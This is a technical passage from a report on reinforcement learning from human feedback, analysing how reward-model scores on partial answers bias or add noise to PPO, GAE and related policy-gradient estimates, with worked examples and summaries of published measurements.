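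An ordinary reward model has no stated continuation policy. If its prefix scores resemble expected rewards, the expectation is presumably over continuations similar to the answers in its training data, which may come from older or quite different language models. The scores would then be somewhat wrong for the policy being trained, even at the start of PPO.

### The KL penalty adds costs the reward model cannot know

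With a KL penalty, V(s_{t+1}) also includes the expected penalties on later tokens. Brown and colleagues exclude a token's own penalty from its action value, so Q(s_t, a_t) = V(s_{t+1}) still holds for every token before the last.

A reward model cannot supply the penalties on later tokens because it receives only text, and the penalties depend on the probabilities that two language models give to that text and its continuations. The people who compared the answers never saw those probabilities either. The penalties also change throughout training because one of the two models is the policy.

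The two-token example shows how much this can matter. Suppose β = 1, the reference model is uniform, and the policy learns to write 1 more often after A.

| Probability of 1 after A | Expected reward | KL penalty | Value of A after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.111 | 0.620 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.193 | 0.607 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.368 | 0.532 |

The value after the penalty peaks at 0.620, which is the soft value. At a probability of 0.9, A earns far more reward than B, but its value is only 0.532, while B's is 0.6 if the policy stays uniform after B. Choosing the token with the higher prefix score would therefore be wrong here, even if the score predicted the final reward perfectly.

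A β of 1 is large, and with β = 0.05 the last penalty in the table would be only 0.018. But real answers have many more tokens. If the policy's average KL divergence from the reference model is 0.1 per token, the penalty over 300 remaining tokens totals 1.5 at β = 0.05, a third of the terminal reward in the summary that Huang and colleagues logged. The missing penalty tends to be largest for early prefixes, because more of the text is still to come. Algorithms can avoid this problem by putting the KL term in the loss instead of in the rewards, as GRPO originally did. The action value then contains only the terminal reward.

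### Does a reward model learn advantages instead?

The argument so far treats the score of a finished answer as a reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024) question this in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*. If they are right, a reward model may already be learning a kind of advantage, which seems to be what PPO needs.

The argument starts with people comparing short clips of behavior, such as an agent walking across a grid toward a goal. Suppose every step has a reward of −1, and one clip shows two steps toward the goal while the other shows two steps away from it. Most people would surely prefer the clip that approaches the goal. But both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual assumption, that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward, implies that they would choose at random.

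Knox and colleagues propose that people respond to regret, meaning how far the behavior falls short of the best possible behavior. The regret of an action is the negative of its optimal advantage, A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s), where the star means that an optimal policy acts from then on. The probability that someone prefers clip 1 is then

P(clip 1 preferred) = σ(sum of A\* over clip 1 − sum of A\* over clip 2).

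In the grid example, the clip that approaches the goal has a regret of 0 and the other has a regret of 4.

The usual training method fits a function g so that its sum over each clip predicts people's choices. If those choices depend on total reward, g approximates the reward, but if they depend on regret, g approximates the optimal advantage A\*, and researchers who call it a reward are mistaken. This mistake is often harmless. The best action in any state has an optimal advantage of zero, so an agent that uses A\* as its reward still has the same optimal policies. The agent could also skip reinforcement learning and pick the action with the highest g.

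The argument makes the strong assumption that people choose according to regret, apart from random noise, which requires them to know what optimal behavior would achieve. The exact results also assume that g has no fitting error. Knox and colleagues cite earlier work in which regret explained a set of human choices better than total reward did, but their own experiments used synthetic preferences generated from the regret model in small grid worlds. They also accept that regret does not describe all human preferences.

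*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) challenges the assumption that the person giving preferences knows how the environment works. In its example, a person wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly and wrongly believes that walking off the left edge of the grid brings the robot back on the right. The person therefore prefers clips in which the robot goes left. A learner that knows the true layout, and assumes the person does too, will conclude that a large reward lies on the left. This seems a serious problem for language models, since people often judge answers on subjects they know less about than the model does.

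For language models, Knox and colleagues treat a whole reply as one action in a conversation. Developers usually train on the score of each reply as if later turns didn't matter, which amounts to a discount factor of zero between turns. Knox and colleagues find this assumption unjustified for a chatbot. If people's preferences follow regret, developers don't need the assumption, because the optimal advantage of a reply already accounts for the rest of the conversation. This changes the interpretation of the score but not the training algorithm.

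This doesn't turn prefix scores into token advantages. An earlier version of the paper, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), treats the whole reply as a single action and generating it token by token as a separate problem within that choice. It takes no position on whether to use reinforcement learning for that problem. If developers use it, the learned advantage of the whole reply replaces the terminal reward R. Theorem 1 still applies, because its proof doesn't depend on what the scores of complete outputs mean.

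One could instead apply the regret model to individual tokens, but then preferences between complete answers cannot be used to distinguish regret from reward. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) restates the conditions under which the regret and reward models of preference make identical predictions: transitions are deterministic, and both sequences start in the same state and end in terminal states. Two complete answers to the same prompt meet these conditions. In the two-token example, the optimal advantages add up to 0 for A1, −1 for A2 and −0.4 each for B1 and B2. These sums are the original rewards minus 1, and the constant cancels when any two answers are compared.

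The models give different scores only if people compare unfinished answers. Under the regret model, A would score 0 and B would score −0.4, which are the best-completion scores minus 1. These would be advantages relative to an optimal writer, but PPO needs advantages relative to the current policy. Marklund and Van Roy's alternative adds the person's estimate of future rewards to the rewards so far. Since tokens before the end receive no reward, an unfinished answer's score would be that estimate alone. It would be a state value, but for whatever continuation the person had in mind, and ordinary preference datasets don't contain the comparisons needed to learn it.

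## Mathematical argument: bias and variance when a prefix score enters the policy gradient

A prefix score will rarely equal the state value exactly, and the harm from the error depends on where the score enters the update. An error can cause bias, which makes the average update wrong, or variance, which scatters individual updates around the average. Sampling more answers reduces variance but not bias. A wrong prefix score usually causes bias when the algorithm uses it as the action value of the token just added, but it causes none when the algorithm subtracts it as a baseline for the next token.

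### The policy gradient with a general weight

Let θ be the parameters of the policy π. For a prompt x, and leaving out the KL penalty for now, training tries to raise the expected terminal reward

J(θ) = Σ_y π(y | x) R(y),

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. Only π depends on θ, and ∇π = π ∇log π, so

∇J = Σ_y π(y | x) R(y) ∇log π(y | x) = E[R ∇log π(y | x)].

The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens:

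∇J = E[Σ_t R ∇log π(a_t | s_t)].

The vector ∇log π(a_t | s_t) is the direction in parameter space that makes token a_t more likely, and here every token's vector has the same weight, R. Now fix a prefix and the token added to it, and average over everything the policy might write afterwards. The average of R is then Q(s_t, a_t) by definition, which gives

∇J = E[Σ_t Q(s_t, a_t) ∇log π(a_t | s_t)].

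Both formulas have the form E[Σ_t Ψ_t ∇log π(a_t | s_t)] with a different weight Ψ_t. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) lists several weights that give the same expected gradient, including the total reward, the reward after the action, the action value and the advantage. The paper's experiments trained simulated robots to walk, but the derivation does not depend on that.

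The weights are interchangeable because of one short identity. At any prefix s,

Σ_a π(a | s) ∇log π(a | s) = Σ_a ∇π(a | s) = ∇1 = 0,

since the probabilities of the next tokens always add up to one. Adding the same number to the weight of every possible next token therefore changes nothing on average.

The two-token example needs only one parameter for its first token, a logit θ with π(A) = σ(θ). At θ = 0 the two tokens are equally likely, and ∇log π is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. With Q(A) = 0.5 and Q(B) = 0.6, the true gradient is

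0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = −0.025.

It is negative, so a correct update makes A slightly less likely.

### A prefix score used as the action value

Suppose the algorithm replaces Q(s_t, a_t) with f(s_{t+1}), the reward model's score on the text including the new token. Subtracting the true gradient from the new one leaves the bias:

bias = E[Σ_t ∇log π(a_t | s_t) (f(s_{t+1}) − Q(s_t, a_t))].

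By the identity above, the bias vanishes if the error f − Q is the same for every token that could follow a given prefix. The scores may be ten points too high after one prefix and three points too low after another. They only have to get the differences between rival next tokens right. For a policy that has a separate logit for each token, the bias in the logit of token a at a prefix is

π(a) (e(a) − ē),

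where e(a) is the error in the score for a and ē is the policy's average error over all next tokens. Training therefore pushes up the tokens that the reward model overrates relative to their rivals.

A reward model with f(A) = 0.9 and f(B) = 0.2 overrates A by 0.4 and underrates B by 0.4, so the bias is +0.2 and the expected gradient is −0.025 + 0.2 = +0.175. The update now makes A more likely instead of less likely, and it is seven times the correct size. If the algorithm also subtracts 0.55, the value of the prompt, a sample of A contributes 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.175 and a sample of B contributes −0.5 × (−0.35) = 0.175. Every sample gives the same gradient estimate with the wrong sign. Because the variance is zero, monitoring the noise in training would not reveal the error.

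If the reward model had overrated both tokens by 0.4, with f(A) = 0.9 and f(B) = 1.0, the expected gradient would have been exactly −0.025. We therefore can't determine from f(A) alone whether it will do harm.

Errors of scale are milder. If f equals 3Q plus any number that depends only on the prefix, the expected gradient is three times too large, and a smaller learning rate corrects it. But if the scale factor varies along the answer, some positions have more influence than they should, and no single learning rate can correct that.

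In a long answer, score errors that repeat are the main concern. Suppose the score jumps whenever a token completes a sentence, because complete sentences look more like the finished answers the reward model was trained on. Noise in the terminal reward would tend to average out across samples, but this error rewards full stops every time, so the policy would learn to write shorter sentences whether or not anyone prefers them.

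### The same score used as a baseline

Now suppose the algorithm keeps a correct weight, such as the terminal reward, and subtracts f(s_t), the score of the text *before* the new token. At each prefix the subtraction changes the expected gradient by

f(s_t) × Σ_a π(a | s_t) ∇log π(a | s_t) = 0.

The expected gradient is correct no matter how inaccurate f is. Schulman and colleagues prove more generally that the baseline can be any function of the states and actions that precede the action being evaluated.

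A prefix's score can serve as an action value or a baseline. In the answer A1, f(A) is the action value for the token A and the baseline for the token 1. When the first token is A, the true gradient with respect to the logit of token 1 is 0.25, because tokens 1 and 2 are equally likely and have rewards of 1 and 0. With f(A) = 0.9 as the baseline, a sample of 1 gives 0.5 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.05 and a sample of 2 gives −0.5 × (0 − 0.9) = 0.45, which average to 0.25. The score therefore doesn't bias the expected update for the second token, even though it reversed the update for A when used as the action value.

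Even with the arbitrary score of 7 that the Bradley-Terry loss permits for A, the estimate would be correct on average. The two samples would give −3 and +3.5, which still average to 0.25, but it would take a great many samples to estimate that average accurately.

The guarantee requires a baseline that does not depend on the token being judged, a condition that is easy to break by accident. Leave-one-out methods meet it because, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, they exclude an answer's own reward from the average they subtract. GRPO includes that reward. With K answers per prompt, this multiplies the expected gradient for that prompt by (K − 1)/K, or 0.875 for eight answers, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, but does not change its direction.

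A critic can also break the condition if it trains on the new samples before it is used to compute their advantages. If it memorized those samples, every advantage estimate would be zero and the policy would learn nothing. Schulman and colleagues avoid this by computing advantages with the old critic and only then training it on the new samples. A frozen reward model cannot fail in this way because it never trains on the samples it scores, which is a small point in favor of using one as a baseline.

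### How much noise each weight leaves

The next table compares weights for the first token in the running example. The variance is for a gradient estimate from a single answer.

| Weight on the first token | Expected gradient | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal reward R | −0.025 | 0.1069 |
| R − 0.55 | −0.025 | 0.03125 |
| R − 2 | −0.025 | 0.557 |
| True action value Q | −0.025 | 0.0756 |
| True advantage, Q − 0.55 | −0.025 | 0 |
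| Wrong score, f − 0.55 | +0.175 | 0 |

With the terminal reward alone, it takes about 171 answers to reduce the gradient estimate's standard error to 0.025, the size of the gradient. Subtracting a baseline of 0.55 reduces this to 50 answers, and subtracting a baseline of 2 raises it to 891. A baseline can therefore require more answers than no baseline, even when it leaves the estimate unbiased. This matters for a reward model because its prefix scores may be much higher or lower than its scores on finished answers.

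The terminal reward with a good baseline also gives a less noisy gradient estimate than the true action value without one. Much of the noise comes from the overall level of the weights on the log-probability gradients, and a baseline can subtract that level without information about which token is better.

But a baseline cannot remove the noise that arises after the token. All of the remaining variance of 0.03125 comes from the policy's choice between 1 and 2 after A, which has nothing to do with whether A was a good choice. The variance of the reward splits into two parts:

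Var(R | s_t) = Var(Q(s_t, a_t) | s_t) + E[Var(R | s_t, a_t) | s_t].

The last term is the variance from randomly sampling the continuation. At the start of the example it is 0.125 out of 0.1275, or 98 percent of the total, and it will usually dominate for early tokens in an answer of several hundred tokens too. Averaging it out requires either many continuations or an estimate of the value *after* the token. The safe use of a prefix score therefore removes only part of the noise, and the risky use is tempting because it could remove the rest.

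Whether the risk is worth taking depends on the size of the error and the number of samples. Suppose the scores were slightly off, with f(A) = 0.54 and f(B) = 0.56. The expected gradient would be −0.005, which is too small but has the right sign, and the bias would be 0.02. The terminal reward with a baseline of 0.55 needs about 78 answers to bring its standard error down to 0.02, so with fewer answers the slightly wrong score gives a lower mean squared error. With f(A) = 0.9 and f(B) = 0.2, the bias would be 0.2, which is larger than the terminal reward's standard error of 0.177 with one answer.

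The state value V is the best possible baseline in the table because the two tokens are equally likely, but it is not always the best. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says the true advantage has the lowest possible variance, while Schulman and colleagues more carefully write "almost the lowest". If the policy chose A with probability 0.9, V would be 0.51, but the best baseline would be 0.59, because rare tokens have larger gradient vectors and should count more in the average. The difference is small in practice. With the true Q as the weight, a baseline of 0.51 would already remove 98 percent of the variance.

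### Generalized advantage estimation mixes both uses

GAE, PPO's usual blend of the observed return and the one-step estimate, uses prefix values in both roles. Let V̂ be the critic's estimate of the state value, set to zero once the text is finished, and define the one-step residual

δ_t = r_t + γ V̂(s_{t+1}) − V̂(s_t).

The GAE estimate of the advantage is

Â_t = δ_t + (γλ) δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² δ_{t+2} + …

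With γ = 1, no KL penalty and n tokens still to come after a_t, this rearranges to

Â_t = (1 − λ) [V̂(s_{t+1}) + λ V̂(s_{t+2}) + … + λ^(n−1) V̂(s_{t+n})] + λ^n R − V̂(s_t).

The final V̂(s_t) is a baseline, so its error adds no bias to the policy gradient. The estimates in the square brackets replace part of the reward, so their errors do cause bias. At λ = 1 the bracketed terms vanish, leaving R − V̂(s_t), which gives an unbiased gradient for any critic. At λ = 0 the estimate is V̂(s_{t+1}) − V̂(s_t), in which the critic's value for the next state fully replaces R.

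With the wrong prefix scores as the critic and f(prompt) = 0.55, the first token's gradient has an expected value of 0.175 − 0.2λ and a variance of 0.03125λ².

| λ | Expected gradient | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.175 | 0 |
| 0.5 | +0.075 | 0.0078 |
| 0.875 | 0 | 0.0239 |
| 0.95 | −0.015 | 0.0282 |
| 1 | −0.025 | 0.03125 |

The gradient has the correct sign only when λ is above 0.875. At the common setting of λ = 0.95, it is 60 percent of its correct size.

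The reassuring result from the two-token example does not extend to long outputs, because the terminal reward has weight λ^n, which shrinks exponentially with the number of tokens remaining, n. For the first token of a 53-token summary, as in the runs that Huang and colleagues documented, the weight at λ = 0.95 is about 0.07. With 1,000 tokens remaining, it is about 5 × 10⁻²³, and the estimate depends almost entirely on the critic's values over roughly the next 20 tokens. An ordinary critic learns from the observed returns, so the terminal reward can still influence early tokens through the critic's training. Frozen prefix scores are not corrected in this way, so using GAE with λ = 0.95 amounts to trusting those scores for tokens far from the end.

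In their robot experiments, Schulman and colleagues usually got the best results with λ between 0.9 and 0.99. They found the bias at λ = 0 "prohibitively large" even with a critic trained for the task, and expected similar trouble from a learned Q. They also consider bias worse than variance in principle, because a biased algorithm can converge to a policy that is not even a local optimum, however many samples it gets. This argument also applies to text generation, but the best λ may not, because generating text is very different from controlling a walking robot.

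Setting λ = 1 removes the bias, but the critic still affects how a single answer's credit is divided. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, point out that the advantages of neighboring tokens then differ by exactly the change in the critic's estimate:

Â_t − Â_{t+1} = V̂(s_{t+1}) − V̂(s_t).

If the critic wrongly values an answer more highly after a bad step, that step gets more credit than the one after it. In one study, PPO critics got the direction of such changes right only about half the time. At λ = 1, each critic value is only a baseline, so these mistakes add noise to the gradient estimate without changing its expected value. At smaller λ, they also change the expected value.

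### Bounds on the bias of token-level and turn-level estimates

In *Hybrid Advantage Estimation with Unified Critic for VLM Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) derive bounds on how a critic's errors grow or shrink under GAE. They train vision-language models that act over several turns, where a turn is everything the model writes before the environment responds. An algorithm can estimate one advantage per token or one per turn. With exact advantages and matching discount factors, both give the same gradient.

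Let e_max be the critic's largest error at any prefix. The bound on the bias of the token-level estimate is

[1 + γ(1 − λ) / (1 − γλ)] e_max,

and for turns of I tokens the bound is the same with γ^I in place of γ. The turn-level bound is lower because the critic's estimate at the end of the turn is discounted more heavily. With γ = 0.99, λ = 0.95 and turns of 100 tokens, the multiplier is 1.83 for tokens and 1.03 for turns. The variance goes the other way. As multiples of the largest variance of a one-step residual, the bounds are about 280 for tokens and 9,400 for turns. Zhang and colleagues average the two estimates to get a compromise.

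For an ordinary chatbot answer with the usual γ = 1, both bias bounds equal 2e_max for any λ below 1, so turns no longer have an advantage. Lowering γ to 0.99 would also change the objective, because a reward 300 tokens away would count for only 5 percent of its value.

The bounds also measure errors in the advantage, not in the gradient. The 1 inside the brackets comes from the critic's error at s_t, which is a baseline error and cancels in the expected gradient, so only the second term matters for the gradient. At λ = 1, the token-level bound is still e_max, even though the expected gradient is exact when γ matches the objective. If the whole answer is one turn, the turn-level estimate is R − V̂(s_0) for every token, and no critic error can bias the gradient.

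*OPPO* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) criticizes this kind of estimate, which GRPO also uses, for weakening the signal at the few tokens that decide the outcome. True advantages add up to R − V(s_0) over an answer. GRPO gives each token this whole amount, up to normalization, rather than an equal share of it, as *OPPO* describes, so the decisive tokens get their full credit on average. *OPPO* also objects, correctly, that the tokens that made no difference get the same weight and that each of them adds noise.

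### Prefix scores paid as rewards

An algorithm can also use the prefix score as the reward for each token. The return for token a_t then includes f(s_{t+1}) and the scores of all later prefixes, so it depends on how many tokens follow.

Suppose every prefix of a 100-token answer scores 0.9 and every prefix of a 300-token answer scores 0.5. The scores sum to 90 and 150, so the worse answer gets the higher total because it is longer. If we subtract 1 from every score, the sums become −10 and −150, and the shorter answer gets the higher total. The Bradley-Terry loss is the same for both sets of scores because it depends only on differences between scores. Training on these totals would therefore favor long or short answers depending on an arbitrary constant.

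Robotics researchers sometimes use this effect on purpose. Schulman and colleagues added 0.2 to the reward at every step of their two-legged walking task to encourage longer episodes. Without this constant, the robot might have learned to end the episode by falling over to avoid further penalties for effort and impact.

Adding prefix scores to the reward can change the ranking of tokens even when all answers have the same length. Suppose the scores f(A) = 0.5 and f(B) = 0.6 were correct at the start of training, and the policy has since learned to write 1 after A with probability 0.65. A is now the better first token, with an expected terminal reward of 0.65 against 0.6 for B. But adding the frozen scores gives A a total of 1.15 and B 1.2, so training would still favor B.

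Paying only the *change* in the score avoids these problems. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, use an ordinary reward model without retraining it and give each token the reward

f(s_{t+1}) − f(s_t).

Adding these rewards from token t to the end cancels the intermediate scores and leaves a return of R − f(s_t), which is the terminal reward with the prefix score as a baseline. The score f(s_{t+1}) is part of the new token's reward, but it cancels when the later rewards are added, so it does not affect that token's return. In the answer A1 from the running example, the wrong scores give token A a reward of 0.9 − 0.55 = +0.35 and token 1 a reward of 1 − 0.9 = +0.1. The return for A is their sum, +0.45, which equals R − 0.55.

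An algorithm that sums the differences in full is therefore unbiased, while one that uses only the immediate difference has the +0.175 gradient from before. In leave-one-out training on whole answers, the differences have no effect, because each answer's total is R − f(prompt), and f(prompt) cancels when the algorithm subtracts the average of the other answers' totals. Li and colleagues report better results than with the terminal reward alone in reinforcement learning experiments, but the algebra gives no reason to think the prefix scores added information about what people want.

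These rewards form an ordinary reward function, so the standard theory applies. The paper describes them as violating the Markov property because each one depends on the previous prefix as well as the current one. However, the state is the entire prefix, so the state and the new token together determine the difference in score.

### Potential-based shaping

The theory in question is potential-based reward shaping, the subject of Ng, Harada and Russell's 1999 theorem. For any function Φ of the state, called the potential, it replaces each reward r_t with

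r̃_t = r_t + γ Φ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t).

With γ = 1, the potentials along the way cancel, and the new return from token t is

(r_t + r_{t+1} + …) + Φ(s_end) − Φ(s_t).

If Φ is zero on finished texts, only −Φ(s_t) remains. Taking expectations gives

Q̃(s_t, a_t) = Q(s_t, a_t) − Φ(s_t) and Ṽ(s_t) = V(s_t) − Φ(s_t).

The potential cancels when we subtract the state value from the action value, so the advantage is unchanged for every policy, not only the optimal one. The exact policy gradient and the set of optimal policies are also unchanged.

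The differences that *RED* uses as rewards are a case of this. Let Φ(s) be f(s) on partial texts and zero on finished ones. The last token's reward is then R − f(s), where s is the prefix just before it. This equals the last difference in *RED* because the reward model's score on a finished answer is R.

The condition at the end is easy to get wrong because f is not zero on finished texts. If a developer adds both the full differences in f and the terminal reward, the return becomes 2R − f(s_t). That doubles the reward relative to the KL penalty, which has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving β. The error is more dangerous for truncated answers. Huang and colleagues gave them a flat −1, but if a truncated text also keeps its potential at the end and scores 4, the penalty becomes a bonus, since the return rises from −1 to 3 before subtracting the prompt's score.

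Li and colleagues give a proof that shaping leaves the advantage unchanged and conclude that PPO will therefore find the same optimal policy. The proof uses exact state values, but PPO has only a critic. If PPO trains on shaped rewards with a critic W, each residual is

r_t + Φ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t) + W(s_{t+1}) − W(s_t),

which is the ordinary residual for a critic equal to W + Φ. Shaping with prefix scores is thus the same as adding them to the critic's estimates. If W has learned V − Φ perfectly, the sum is V and all is well. Until then, the errors of W + Φ bias the gradient whenever λ is below 1.

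In the running example, suppose the critic initially outputs zero everywhere and λ = 0.95. With the ordinary terminal reward, the expected gradient for the first token is −0.024, close to the true −0.025. Shaping with f(A) = 0.9 and f(B) = 0.2 changes it to −0.015. If the developer also initializes the critic from the reward model, as is common, the effective critic is 2f and the expected gradient is only −0.006. With λ below about 0.93, this gradient would have the wrong sign, although the optimal policy is still the same in theory.

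*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) proved a closely related result for Q-learning, an algorithm that improves a table of action values step by step. A learner that receives shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to its table. The guarantee about the optimal policy does not limit how long the learner takes to reach it. Good potentials can speed up learning, but bad ones can slow it badly. In tasks where the learner must find a goal, starting values that are too low can make the search exponentially long.

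Another step in the appendix of *RED* brings the shortcut back in. Li and colleagues write the best KL-regularized policy as

π(a_t | s_t) ∝ π_ref(a_t | s_t) exp((f(s_{t+1}) − f(s_t)) / β),

as if the immediate difference were all that mattered in choosing a token. The correct formula uses the soft value of s_{t+1} in place of f(s_{t+1}), so theirs holds only if the two differ by the same amount for every next token. With β = 1, a uniform reference model and the wrong scores, their formula chooses A with probability 0.67. The correct probability is 0.505.

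### Are terminal rewards enough?

*Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2025) comes close to concluding that values for partial text are unnecessary. It assumes that every token has a true reward that nobody can observe, and that the reward model's score for a complete answer is the (possibly discounted) sum of those rewards. Its main theorem states that, under these assumptions, the complete-answer score is enough to estimate the policy gradient of the hidden token rewards without bias.

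With γ = 1 the proof is short:

1. Start with the policy gradient, weighting each token by its action value, which is the expected sum of its own hidden reward and all later ones.
2. Add the hidden rewards of the earlier tokens to this weight. They depend only on the prefix, so they act as a baseline and leave the expected gradient unchanged.
3. The weight is now the expected sum of *all* the hidden rewards, given the prefix and the new token.
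4. By assumption this sum is the score of the complete answer, so the weight is the expected terminal reward after the token.

That last quantity is Q(s_t, a_t) as this report defines it. The theorem is correct, and it helps answer the claim that training on terminal rewards must ignore the contribution of individual tokens. A corollary replaces the expectation with the score of the one answer the policy wrote, as GRPO and leave-one-out methods do. He and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces "an apparent margin of error".

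We can test how much that concession matters by giving the running example hidden rewards. Suppose A earns 0.3, followed by 0.7 for token 1 or −0.3 for token 2, so the totals are still 1 and 0. With no baseline, the two possible gradient samples for the second token's logit after A are 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 and −0.5 × (−0.3) = 0.15 using the hidden rewards, and 0.5 and 0 using the totals. Both pairs average 0.25, as the theorem implies, but the variance is 0.01 with the hidden rewards and 0.0625 with the totals. Using the totals therefore takes more than six times as many samples to reach the same precision. For the first token, the variance was 0.1069 with a sampled terminal reward and zero with the true advantage.

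The "all you need" claim therefore holds only for the average over unlimited samples. He et al. say that an algorithm "has the capability of token-level modeling" if its gradient is unbiased. GRPO meets this definition even though it gives every token in an answer the same weight. The definition leaves out how many answers it takes to learn which tokens helped, and reducing that number is the reason for wanting values of partial text. He et al. do discuss variance in their remarks, where they expect PPO's separate baseline for each prefix to give smoother gradients than GRPO's single baseline for the prompt.

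The broad version of the theorem also covers actor-critic algorithms such as PPO, but the proof for these again assumes exact values. When the critic is imperfect, the gradient of 0.175 − 0.2λ is a counterexample, because the only reward is terminal, the algorithm is actor-critic, and the estimate is biased for every λ below 1. He and colleagues mention this bias in a separate remark on GAE, but the theorem's statement does not exclude it.

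The paper also recommends V(s_t) as a near-optimal baseline. The derivation treats Q(s_t, a_t) and ∇log π(a_t | s_t) as independent. If they were, their product would average to zero and there would be nothing to learn at that prefix, so the assumption is at best a rough approximation. The recommendation is still sound, for the reasons given above.

Their algorithm, TRePO, estimates the values before and after a token by sampling complete continuations and averaging their terminal rewards. This avoids relying on either a single noisy terminal reward or a possibly biased prefix score, but it requires generating much more text. To save computation, He and colleagues suggest sampling at only some positions, interpolating between them, and starting with the continuation that always picks the most likely token. Starting with that continuation can bring the bias back. If the policy writes 1 after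 A with probability 0.55, the true value of A is 0.55, but the most likely continuation always earns 1. A would then look much better than B, which always earns 0.6, even though A is slightly worse.

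## Direct measurement: how ordinary reward models score partial outputs

Prefix scores bias a policy gradient when their errors differ between candidate next tokens, and the size of those errors in real models cannot be derived algebraically. Several groups have scored unfinished answers with ordinary reward models, and their results seem at first to conflict. In one study, scores taken halfway through two answers were barely better than chance at picking the better answer. In others, partial scores correlated strongly with final scores.

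### Two ways to query a reward model early

One way to score a partial answer is to run the reward model over the text and read its output layer at the chosen token. The other is to cut the text at that token and submit the fragment as if it were a complete answer, normally with an end-of-sequence token added.

In a left-to-right transformer, the internal state at a token cannot depend on later tokens, so cutting the text after a token does not change the score there. The only choice that affects the score is whether to add an end marker after the fragment. If the marker is added, the score comes from the kind of position where training applied the loss, but it rates the fragment as a finished answer. Otherwise, the score comes from a position where training applied no loss.

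Some reward models are built on text encoders such as DeBERTa, in which every position draws on every other position, including later ones. Scoring a partial answer with such a model therefore requires cutting the text and running the model again.

### Reading the score halfway through

Nikulkov read the output layer mid-sequence, as the shortcut would in PPO. The paper's baselines are seven reward models trained with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on the last token. Nikulkov trained them on nine tenths of Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K-v0.2, a public set of about 80,000 answer pairs labeled with the better answer, and tested them on the rest. For each test pair, Nikulkov compared the two scores at the end of the answers and again at their midpoints, and counted how often the preferred answer scored higher, where guessing would give 50 percent.

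| Base model (parameters) | Accuracy, full answers | Accuracy, first halves | Mean squared change per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9% | 48.0% | 5.35 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5% | 52.3% | 3.91 |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.3% | 50.4% | 8.12 |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3% | 52.0% | 4.27 |
| Qwen3 14B | 93.2% | 60.1% | 1.79 |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5% | 60.1% | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% | 51.1% | 9.18 |

Five of the seven models are within about two points of chance. Differences that small mean little, since another Llama baseline in the same paper got 53.4 percent. The two largest models both reached 60.1 percent, which shows some real signal, but going from 14 to 32 billion parameters did not improve accuracy. The result also doesn't depend on the Skywork data. Nikulkov trained baselines on three preference datasets and tested each on all three, and midpoint accuracy stayed between 48.9 and 53.8 percent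 across the nine combinations.

The ordinary reward model's score at the midpoint of an answer leaves out information in the text about which answer is better. Models that Nikulkov trained to score prefixes reached up to 88.9 percent accuracy on the same half-answers. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) similarly found that reward models trained on answers cut to 50 or 40 percent of their length did about as well on a standard benchmark as models trained on whole answers.

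The last column of the table also counts against the shortcut. For the Llama model, the score typically changes by about 3 points from one token to the next, enough to move a Bradley-Terry probability from 50 to 95 percent. A true state value could hardly move that much at every token. Its changes would be advantages, which average to zero at each prefix, so their squares summed over an answer would equal, on average, the variance of the final reward for that prompt. With a mean squared change of 9.18 per token, a 200-token answer would imply a variance of about 1,800, or a standard deviation of about 43 points in the final score. If the changes were spread evenly along the answer, the squared gap between a prefix's score and the final score would average about 900, but Nikulkov measured 13.6.

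So later tokens reverse most of the changes in the score, but PPO with λ = 0 would use each change as a token's advantage.

### Correlations with the final score

*Adaptive Blockwise Search* reports much more favorable results. Llama 3.1 8B answered 50 prompts from HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, in blocks of 32 tokens, up to 128 tokens. A DeBERTa reward model with 0.3 billion parameters scored the text after each block. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* calls this a process reward model, but it was trained on ordinary human preference data.

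The Pearson correlation between the partial and final scores rose from 0.51 after the first block to 0.97 after the third, and Kendall's rank correlation rose from 0.42 to 0.84. Kendall's coefficient is the share of pairs that two scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so the partial and final scores agreed on the order of 71 percent of pairs after the first block and 92 percent after the third.

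Two earlier papers also found positive correlations, this time with left-to-right reward models. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, cut answers wherever the language model's next-token prediction was uncertain, on the theory that a new unit of meaning starts there. Partial scores at these cuts correlated strongly with final scores, and comparing answers by partial score identified the preferred one almost as accurately as comparing them by full-answer score. The correlation grew as the prefix got longer.

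Li and colleagues infer from this that an ordinary reward model approximates the state value at such points, with the base model writing the rest. Their data conflict with this in one respect, because longer prefixes score higher on average. Their decoding algorithm raises its acceptance threshold as the answer grows to allow for this. True state values, averaged over a policy's own answers, would be the same at token 10 as at token 100, because both averages equal the average final reward.

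Much of the drift would cancel in a policy gradient, since every ordinary next token makes the prefix one token longer. The end-of-sequence token is the exception, because stopping earns the exact terminal reward, while continuing gets a prefix score that is too low by all the remaining drift. Training on these scores would therefore favor stopping early.

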